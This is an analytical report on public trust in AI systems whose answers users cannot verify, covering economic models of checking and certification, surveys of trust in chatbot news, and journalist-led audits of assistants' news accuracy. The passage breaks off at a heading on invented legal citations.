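# Public trust in AI systems whose outputs users cannot verify and no trusted body checks

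## Why trust is fragile when nobody can check the answer

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on AI systems, and on the companies behind them, when a wrong answer would leave them worse off. It became more important with generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. People now get news, legal research, medical advice and mathematical proofs from these systems. Often they cannot tell whether an answer is right, or could tell only by doing most of the work themselves.

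People have long relied on things they cannot check themselves. Lift passengers do not inspect the cable, and few patients can judge a prescription. Inspectors, drug regulators and licensing boards do the checking for them, under rules that the public has at least heard of. Few such bodies exist for AI systems, and none has the standing of a drug regulator.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for certification, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The survey found that 59% of the American public, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Whether this low confidence is a problem to fix depends on how much confidence the companies deserve, which an opinion poll cannot measure.

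### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By this definition, an employee who cooperates with a colleague she distrusts because a manager will punish any betrayal is not showing trust, since she runs little risk. Applied to AI, trust is the willingness to depend on a system or company that one cannot monitor or control.

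Trustworthiness is how far a system or company deserves that dependence, whatever people believe. Mayer and colleagues broke it into ability (the skills for the job), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). They studied these qualities as the truster perceives them, but this report uses the word for the qualities a system or company actually has. Their point that ability is specific to a domain still applies. A colleague trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer, and a chatbot that writes good code may give poor answers about drug doses.

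Engineers who study automation have worried for decades about whether people's trust in machines matches what the machines can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and calls this match calibration. People who trust a machine more than its abilities warrant misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave a useful machine idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

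More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. If a campaign made the public more willing to follow a bad medical chatbot, it would achieve its goal of raising trust but hurt people.

Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Someone who trusts every chatbot about equally may have the right level of trust on average and still choose badly between them. A badge that raised trust in good and bad systems equally would not improve resolution, even if it did well in a survey. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People rely on things they distrust when they have no alternative, so a rise in use is weak evidence of a rise in trust.

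Lee and See list three bases for trust in a machine: how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust tends to be stable when it draws on several of these and can be volatile when it rests on one. A person who asks a chatbot for advice learns little about its performance, because wrong answers look much like right ones, and cannot see how it works. Their trust has to rest on reputation, hearsay, and guesses about the company's motives. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. AI mostly lacks that backing, which is the main reason to expect trust in it to be fragile, whether the current level is high or low.

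### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson drew the basic distinction in 1970 and later restated it in *Advertising as Information*. Buyers can inspect a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before paying. They learn about an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, by using the product, and if they dislike it, their main power is to stop buying that brand. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

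Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples of credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car owner who drives away happy with a running engine but cannot tell whether it needed a small adjustment or the expensive part on the bill. Because only sellers know what the buyer needs, they can do too little, do too much, or charge for work they never did. One old piece of advice is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot, which lets the customer check a little of the work.

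Some evidence suggests that the buyer's ignorance matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from other patients in ways besides knowledge, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

AI outputs fall all along this range. Code that the user runs at once is mostly an experience good, because running it shows whether it works, although a security hole may stay hidden for years. A user could check a summary of a long document before relying on it, but only by reading the document, which the summary was meant to avoid. Medical advice is often fully a credence good, because the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good. A rash that goes away might have gone anyway, and one that stays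 might not have responded to better advice. The category also depends on who is asking, since a dermatologist can judge the same answer in seconds. Because people use the same chat window for all these purposes, a user who trusts the system because its code ran may also trust its advice, which nobody has tested. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity, meaning trust in a whole system that ignores differences between its parts.

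### When it pays to check

People could in principle check many AI answers but don't. Laziness or awe may play a part, though we can explain the lack of checking without either.

A user who checks pays the cost of checking every time, while a user who doesn't check pays only when the answer turns out wrong. Checking is therefore worth it only if its cost is below the probability of an error multiplied by the loss that an error would cause. Suppose a tool gets 5% of its answers wrong, an uncaught error costs $100, and a check takes $8 worth of the user's time. Skipping the check costs $5 on average. A sensible user skips it, and so does every other user in the same position. Over a thousand answers about fifty errors go through, at a total cost of $5,000, and that is still cheaper than $8,000 of checking. (The sum assumes a check that finds every error. If it finds 60% of them, it must cost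 under $3 to be worth doing.)

A more accurate tool can let more errors through if users check answers only when checking costs less than the expected loss. Suppose a check costs $8 and an uncaught error costs $100. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss is $10 per answer, so users check and catch every error. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is $5, so they don't check. Each user is then $3 better off per answer, but uncaught errors rise from zero to fifty per thousand answers. This calculation omits losses that fall on someone other than the user, such as a client or a patient.

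*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) refines this by letting the user decide how long to check as well as whether to check. In its main example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it causes ten hours of work later. The user should stop checking when the remaining chance of an error falls to about 0.85%, which is the five minutes needed to find an error divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching it. A tool that errs less often than this is not worth checking. For any tool that errs more often, a user who knows the true error rate stops at the same 0.85%, so improving the tool shortens the checks but doesn't reduce the errors that get through.

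But that user needs to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident a tool's error rate is below the threshold, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of task and find no errors. Few individuals will do this, and it would be wasteful if they all did. A single trusted body could do the check for everyone, at least until the tool changed.

A user who misjudges the error rate loses time, and loses more by overrating the tool than by underrating it. In the same example, with a tool well above the threshold, a user who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses about 33 once the missed errors are counted. Underrating the tool by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in AI drafts against company filings. When told that the drafter erred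 ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model working to stated costs, so the result supports the logic of Lijo's model but is not evidence about people.

The problem is worse when the user works for an employer, because the worker decides whether to check the AI's output but bears only part of the loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's default numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the task takes 2.5 units of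 effort, a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and hands it over unchecked loses 1.4 units from the lower chance of success but saves the 2.5 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units and gains only 0.75 from the worker's lighter load. The worker is therefore better off and the employer worse off, even though the model includes no bias or misjudgement. The paper also shows that tiny differences in the ability to check can switch a worker from one way of working to another, and that a better AI can make some workers' output worse.

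*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the effort of checking outputs limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Fields pulled from a form are quick to verify, so a tool that extracts them is worthwhile even if someone reviews every output. In work that depends on judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so full review uses up the time the tool saves.

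Users' reports fit the rule fairly well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), 38% of participants said they always verify the information they get, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error, which is roughly an intuitive version of the multiplication above. These figures are self-reported, and people who said they always verify probably do so less often than that.

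### How bad tools drive out good ones

A user who doesn't check an AI tool's answers doesn't learn whether the tool is any good. When most users don't check, buyers can't tell which tools deserve a higher price. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this problem in the used car market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

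Suppose a good AI tool is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $60 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10 to supply. If q is the share of good tools on offer, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 100q + 20(1 − q).

When q is 0.6, the price is $68. Good suppliers make $8 on each tool and bad ones make $58, so if anyone can enter the market, most newcomers will be bad. When q falls to 0.5, the price is $60 and good suppliers break even. Below 0.5, they lose money on every sale and leave. At 0.4, for example, buyers would pay only $52. Once the good suppliers have left, buyers realize that only bad tools remain, and the price drops to $20.

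At that point buyers pay $20 for tools worth $20, so nobody is being cheated, but the good tools no longer sell. If 40 out of 100 tools are good, trading all of them would create $2,200 of value above cost, while trading only the bad ones creates $600. Akerlof argued that dishonesty in general does harm by driving away honest business, as well as through the money customers lose. Economists call the process that drives good products out of a market adverse selection.

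The result can be more drastic when quality varies across a range. In Akerlof's own example, the value of cars to their owners is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both sides. But at any price p, owners offer only the cars they value below p. Those cars are worth p/2 on average to their owners and three quarters of p to buyers, so no buyer will pay p and no cars are sold.

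Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the argument to AI companies. A company that pays for safety teams and outside attacks on its own systems cannot charge more for the result, because careless competitors describe their products in the same words. Publishing the system's weaknesses doesn't help much either, because regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use them against the company, while companies that keep quiet avoid that risk. Readers also have little reason to believe claims that nobody verified. Investors seem to be in the same position as customers. Of 56 venture-capital practitioners in a 2026 survey that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

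The sample is small, and the Digital Trust Council has a remedy to promote. The argument can hold even if careful AI companies stay in the market. The paper's examples are companies that stayed but cut back, such as Meta, which disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics & Society division. Cutting back is milder than the outcome in the arithmetic, though the incentive behind it may be the same. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) set up a market of this kind to test whether buyers of AI tools behave as the theory assumes.

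### What a certifier changes

An obvious remedy is to have someone else sort the good tools from the bad, but the terms for this are often confused. A third-party audit is an examination of a system or company, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built nor bought it. Certification is a formal statement by a body that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. A certification label is the mark that announces the certification to users, and it is all that most of them see. For example, an outside laboratory conducts an audit when it runs a medical chatbot through a thousand test cases and reports the errors. If a standards body then declares that the chatbot meets its standard, that is certification, and the badge on the screen is the label. Any of these can exist without the others. An audit may lead to a damning report and no certificate, and a certificate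 may be based on paperwork that the company filled in itself.

Suppose a certifier joins the market above and passes good tools at a rate s and bad tools at a rate f. The share of good tools among those that pass is then qs / (qs + (1 − q)f), and buyers will pay the average value of the tools that pass. In the failing market, where q = 0.4, if the certifier passes nine good tools in ten (s = 0.9), the outcome depends on the share of bad tools it passes.

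| Share of bad tools that pass (f) | Good share among certified tools | Price of a certified tool | Do good suppliers stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 75% | $80 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 60% | $68 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 50% | $60 | Break even |
| 0.8 | 43% | $54 | No |
| 0.9 | 40% | $52 | No |

At f = 0.2 the certificate keeps the market working, because certified tools sell for $80 and good suppliers who pass make a profit. At f = 0.8 the price is about $54, only two dollars more than with no certifier, and good suppliers still leave. In the last row the certifier passes good and bad tools at the same rate, so its certificate carries no information. A certificate is useful only to the extent that the certifier is able and willing to refuse tools. Akerlof made this point in passing about schools that certify their pupils' abilities, writing that the certifying establishment "must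 be credible".

How strict a certifier must be depends on the share of good tools in the market. Good suppliers stay if f is no higher than s × q / (1 − q). The certifier can therefore pass up to 60% of bad tools when 40% of all tools are good, but only 10% of bad tools when 10% of all tools are good. Certification has to be strictest where good tools are rarest, but in a new industry a strict certifier may well find the fewest willing applicants there.

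The calculation also assumes that buyers know f. If they believe the certifier passes 20% of bad tools when it really passes 80%, they will pay $80 for a certified tool worth $54 on average. Good suppliers will stay and the market will look healthy, but the label will have led buyers to trust the tools too much. Buyers can't easily discover the mistake, because they needed the certifier to judge the tools for them.

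### What the arithmetic leaves out

The applicant usually pays the certifier, and the fee can help deter suppliers of bad tools. Suppose only good tools apply, so certified tools sell for $100. A bad tool would sell for $20 uncertified, so its supplier gains $80 if it passes. If bad tools pass with probability f = 0.2, applying is worth $16 on average to a bad supplier. A good supplier has a nine in ten chance of gaining $40, so applying is worth $36. Any fee between $16 and $36 therefore keeps bad suppliers away and good ones in. At f = 0.8, applying is worth $64 to a bad supplier, and any fee high enough to deter bad suppliers also deters good ones. But the fee is also the certifier's income, and suppliers prefer to apply where they expect to pass. When a certifier is lenient, low-quality sellers have the most to gain from a seal, a pattern seen in privacy seals for websites.

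Repeat attempts matter just as much, because refusals lose their effect if a supplier who fails can try again or go to another certifier. If f is 0.2 and attempts are independent, a bad tool has a 67% chance of holding a certificate after five attempts. The price of certified tools then falls just below $60, and the market that the certifier had rescued fails again. Certifiers would prevent this by publishing their refusals as well as their successes.

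The simple model also treats each sale as the last, but real buyers come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how far the threat of losing a customer's future business can enforce promises when no court will. Akerlof had already listed brand names and chains among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, since disappointed customers can stop buying the brand. The threat of losing repeat business protects users of AI tools whose failures are easy to see, and people who use a coding assistant every day soon learn how it tends to behave. It does much less for buyers of credence goods, because a customer who never finds out that the advice was bad has no reason to leave.

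Guarantees and legal liability instead move the loss to the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition alone keeps expert sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that either the buyer can verify what the seller supplied or the law holds the seller liable for inadequate treatment. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) use a small model market as a benchmark before simulating it with AI agents. With self-interested sellers, theory predicts a total income of 12 in that market without verifiability or liability, and 24 with either one. Erlei and Meub also note that liability often fails in practice because an expert's fraud or negligence is frequently impossible to prove. A claimant has to know that the answer was wrong, and show that it caused the harm and that the seller was at fault. A patient who followed a chatbot's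 advice and recovered slowly may have no way to know whether the advice was wrong.

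## Chatbots as a source of news: growing use, low trust, little checking

Chatbot answers about news are among the easier ones to check. They usually come with links that a reader can open in seconds, and journalists who know the story can grade them without the AI company's help. If trust follows quality on any subject, it should do so on news. Opinion surveys only partly support the claim, often assumed in discussions of trust in AI, that the public has lost that trust.

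### Whether trust has fallen

The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its figures on this go back to 2021 and leave out the few people who gave no answer.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
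|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was making generative AI familiar to the public. Since then, the share of Americans who are concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, a small range given the margin of error of 1.8 points. But concern among young adults has kept rising.

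The question also measures mood, which is a poor measure of trust. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may still depend on it every day, and may fear it partly because she thinks it does the job well. Pew found that worry about job losses was also rising.

Questions about the companies come closer to measuring trust. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it. In 2025, Pew also found that 59% had low confidence in the companies. If Pew worded the question the same way both times, trust in the companies was already low in 2025 and has stayed about the same.

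British opinion looks similar. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons "aren't fans of AI giants". Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) drew on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic and concluded that people trust the makers even less than they trust AI. Not being a fan is a loose measure of distrust, though, because people often use products from companies they dislike.

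People also care who is using the AI. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. More respondents expected generative AI to improve their dealings with healthcare, science and search engines than expected it to make them worse. The reverse was true for news media, government and politicians. A summary of the 2026 edition on a research-notes site, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), attributes the pessimism to perceived dishonesty. If that second-hand account is right, the doubt concerns what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, and a more accurate model would do little to remove it.

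Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, compares attitudes in more than 30 countries in 2025. People in Indonesia and China were very likely to agree with favourable statements about AI, while people in Japan were among the least likely. India and Nigeria ranked highest for both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, and Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were low on both. Between 2024 and 2025, trust dropped notably in some countries, while several attitudes in Indonesia became much more favourable. Coats (2026), in *Survey*, reported that US consumers trust AI far less than people in other countries do, especially when it appears in news.

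These rankings depend heavily on the questionnaire. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher found that respondents in Japan and Argentina tended to be more positive about AI than those in Denmark, France, the UK and the US. Japan therefore ranks near the bottom of one international comparison and near the top of another. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so it would be unwise to rely on any country's exact rank in either.

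### Who trusts chatbots for news

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences every year for its *Digital News Report*. A chapter of the 2026 edition, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% of respondents worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. In the United States, 13% of adults said in February 2026 that they got news from chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*.

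These users are mostly people who already follow the news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also high among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news. People who follow the news closely should be better able than most to notice when an answer is wrong.

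Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was higher among chatbot users (44%) than non-users (17%). Those two rates average to 20% only if users are about a ninth of the sample, close to the 10% who get news from chatbots each week. The low overall figure is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't get news this way, and it shows reluctance to start rather than bad experiences with chatbots.

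A later survey found much more trust among users. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers the six countries from the year before plus Australia, Finland and Norway. Simon, who co-wrote the report, describes the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). In the six original countries, the share of people using AI for news each week rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026, while the share using it to get information of any kind rose from 11% to 24% to 38%. Across all nine countries, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions and 76% of those who used it for advice.

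| Who answered | What they judged | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users, worldwide, 2026 | News from chatbots | 17% |
| All respondents, worldwide, 2026 | News from chatbots | 20% |
| Users, worldwide, 2026 | News from chatbots | 44% |
| People who had seen AI answers in search results, six countries, 2025 | Those answers | 50% |
| People who had used AI for news, nine countries, 2026 | The answers they got | 72% |

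The 44% and 72% figures describe similar groups but differ by 28 points. The countries and dates differ, but the wording may matter more. One figure concerns news from chatbots as a category, and the other concerns answers that people had asked for and received. Trust seems to be higher when the question is closer to a person's own experience.

Users might trust chatbots more because they have seen them do well. Or people who distrust chatbots may never start using them, or may soon stop, leaving only users who trust them. Surveys that interview each person once cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even if experience does raise trust, users may be responding more to chatbots' speed and clarity than to their accuracy.

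Knowledge of AI, by contrast, may reduce use and trust. According to the fg-zettelkasten summary, the 2026 survey included a true-or-false test of AI literacy. Once the researchers controlled for awareness of AI, people who scored higher used and trusted it slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. The effect is small and the account is second-hand, but the result is what one would hope to see if trust responds to information.

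### Whether readers open the links

In 27 markets covered by the *Digital News Report*, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are shares of all respondents, and only 9% used chatbots for news at all. About 44% of the people who get news from chatbots therefore say they always or often open the sources, though both figures are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. Publishers have reason to worry about the 4%, because it indicates how many readers chatbots send them, but it is not evidence that chatbot users hardly ever check the sources.

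In the 2025 survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure for ChatGPT, with one user in four claiming to click through. All these figures are self-reported. The Reuters Institute warns that poor memory and the wish to give a respectable answer can distort such figures, and respondents probably overstate how often they click.

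People sometimes open a source for reasons other than checking the answer. Among chatbot users who click through, the most common reason is wanting more detail (51%), though users of search engines (59%) and social media (60%) give this reason more often. Chatbot users are more likely than either group to click to verify the news or learn about its source. In the 2025 survey, many people said they check AI search answers on health or politics against other sources, which fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when an error would do serious harm.

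Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. It makes sense for a reader who trusts no newspaper. But that reader is then relying on the chatbot as an independent checker, with no better way to check the chatbot than to check the newspaper.

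### How journalists graded the answers

Somebody else can check the answers for all of these readers. In June and July 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test of the assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers in 14 languages, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

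The companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), explains the method. Every broadcaster graded answers from all four assistants to the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". This produced 2,640 answers, and questions of local interest brought the total to more than 3,000. The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, gave the necessary context, separated opinion from fact, and supported its claims with suitable sources. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead the user.

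By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue (EBU, 2025). Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Counting minor faults, 81% of answers had some problem, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The others averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. On a comparable measure, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

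The guide's examples include errors that a reader could have caught by opening a single link. ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope after his death, though the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on the website of the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not made one. In another answer, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that does not exist.

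Readers could have missed other errors even after opening the cited source. Copilot gave NATO's membership as 30 countries and left out Sweden, which had joined in 2024. It cited a Canadian news story from 2023 and reported it accurately, so a reader who opened the story would have found the wrong answer confirmed unless she also checked the date. ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the number for "the UK and Europe", a mistake that is hard to spot without knowing roughly what the European figure should be.

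Some of the marking was strict. A grader at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE faulted ChatGPT for writing that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". An editor might well insist on the difference, but it would mislead few readers about French politics. The guide's examples illustrate types of error and do not show how often graders counted such slight errors as significant.

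### What an outside test can establish

The broadcasters did not need the companies' cooperation, because anyone can put a question to a public chatbot. They also had an advantage over most outside testers, because a broadcaster such as the BBC is well placed to notice when an assistant misreports its stories. A test like this can show what kinds of errors occur, how products compare on the same questions and, if repeated, whether the products are improving.

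The 45% figure is much weaker as an estimate of how often chatbots get the news wrong in ordinary use. With 3,000 independent answers, its margin of error would be under two points. But most of the answers came from the same 30 questions, and a hard question is probably hard for many of the assistants in many of the languages. In the extreme case, where the answers to each question were either all right or all wrong, the test would have only 30 independent results and a margin of about 18 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two. The 30 questions were also not a random sample of what people ask, and only the companies have the records of real conversations needed to draw one.

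The companies also hold the evidence on what causes these problems. An outsider can see that Gemini's sourcing was poor but cannot tell whether the search system, the model or the way the product displays links was at fault, or whether staff knew about the problem and were already fixing it.

The 45% also has no comparable figure for human journalism. Newspaper articles omit context and misquote people too. The test did not grade human journalism on the same questions by the same rules, so it shows that the assistants fell short of a standard but not how much worse off their users were than newspaper readers.

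The graders also had an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Their interest doesn't make the grades wrong, and the guide describes many of the errors in enough detail for readers to judge them, but it is a reason to want someone with less at stake to repeat the work.

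*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to that. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day. They graded the answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (balance on democratic questions, for example). Daily testing can reveal changes in a chatbot's accuracy that a single round of questions would miss.

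Full Fact's results were mixed, and milder than the broadcasters'. Models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. But they also presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The broadcasters had found similar faults. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, subtly lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories. The fact that separate teams found the same types of error is better evidence than any one team's percentage.

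The percentages also go out of date quickly. The EBU wants to repeat its test on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then the companies had replaced the models behind the assistants, so the finding that Gemini was the worst of four in the summer of 2025 is little help to someone choosing a chatbot today. Full Fact plans a series of reports over a year, which would be more useful to that person if it continues.

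Public trust in the assistants did not match how well they handled news. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher ran their 2025 survey between early June and mid-July, almost exactly when the journalists were grading the assistants' answers. Across the six countries surveyed, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini and 12% trusted Copilot. Yet Gemini's rate of significant issues was more than double that of each of the other assistants, including Copilot. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about the brands in general, not their news answers. But trust appears to have followed fame more than performance, a mismatch Lee and See would call poor resolution. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher attribute the very low scores of lesser-known brands mostly to low awareness.

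### Convenience or misplaced confidence

More people are using chatbots for news, even though most say they don't trust them for it. Convenience may explain this, and Simon's figures seem to support that explanation. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose getting a faster and easier answer, 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

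Convenience can explain why someone asks a chatbot instead of searching, but a moderate level of trust explains why they accept the reply. Similarly, people choose the nearest pharmacy because it is near, but they would stop going if they thought the pills were fake. The Reuters Institute's data are consistent with this. In markets where people trust chatbots more for news, they also use them more for news, and this link is considerably stronger than it is for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. If convenience alone drove chatbot use, we would expect a weaker link.

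Headline figures also exaggerate how many people use what they distrust. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 49% of Americans used chatbots and 59% distrusted the companies. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of Americans both used chatbots and distrusted the companies. If distrust were equally common among users and non-users, the overlap would be 29%. The true overlap can't be worked out from the two totals alone, and it could be higher than 29%. In the worldwide news survey, 56% of users did not express trust in chatbot news, but this group was only about 6% of all respondents and included people who were neutral or unsure.

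The other reading is that people distrust AI in general but still rely uncritically on the answers it gives them. A person can worry about AI's effect on jobs and dislike the companies, yet believe what a chatbot tells her about a tariff. The general distrust fits the surveys well. In 2025, half of those who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, while no AI brand was trusted by more than 29% of the public in the same six countries. These figures cover different groups, since many people had never heard of some brands, but the direction of the gap is consistent with this reading.

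There is less support for the claim that people trust chatbot news uncritically. Sizeable minorities say they often open the links, and people say they take more care over health and politics. Those who never check may sensibly decide that trivial questions don't need it. It is also hard to show that 72% trust is too high by comparing it with a 20% rate of major accuracy problems. Surveys have no agreed scale for trust, and a person might reasonably trust a source that is right four times in five about football transfers but not about a drug recall. To test whether people trust chatbots too much, researchers would have to give them answers containing known errors and watch how they used those answers.

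On balance, the second reading explains more of the evidence if the word "uncritically" is dropped. Most regular users trust the answers they get, but it is doubtful whether they trust the right ones.

### What people say would help

People in the 2025 survey said they were more comfortable with news when humans had a larger role in making it. While 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the figure was 21% if a human oversaw the process, 43% if a human led with some help from AI, and 62% if the news was made entirely by humans. Oversight alone added just nine points, perhaps because people doubt that it happens. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trust the news, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Believing that journalists check AI output may lead people to trust the news,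 or people who already trust journalists may assume that they check.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what people would do. People can tell a pollster they want human review without having to wait for it, and the same people may choose an instant answer over a reviewed one that arrives an hour later. Experiments that show people actual labels are a better test.

Familiar news brands might also help. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey results suggesting that people trust an AI answer about as much as the outlets it cites. It appeared in *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, who would benefit if AI companies needed them. The idea is still plausible, since readers who cannot judge an answer directly may well judge it by its sources. But the assistant chooses which outlets to name, and the broadcasters found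 serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers. If a respected name raises trust whether or not the article supports the claim, it will also raise trust in answers that misquote the article.

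## Invented citations in legal work: errors that courts can catch

Lawyers support claims by citing earlier decisions, which anyone can look up to see whether they exist and what they held. Readers can also open the links in a chatbot's news answer, but they usually have little at stake. In a lawsuit, each side pays lawyers to find the other's mistakes, and a judge can punish whoever made them. Courts could therefore catch false citations long before chatbots began to produce them.

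### Mata v. Avianca

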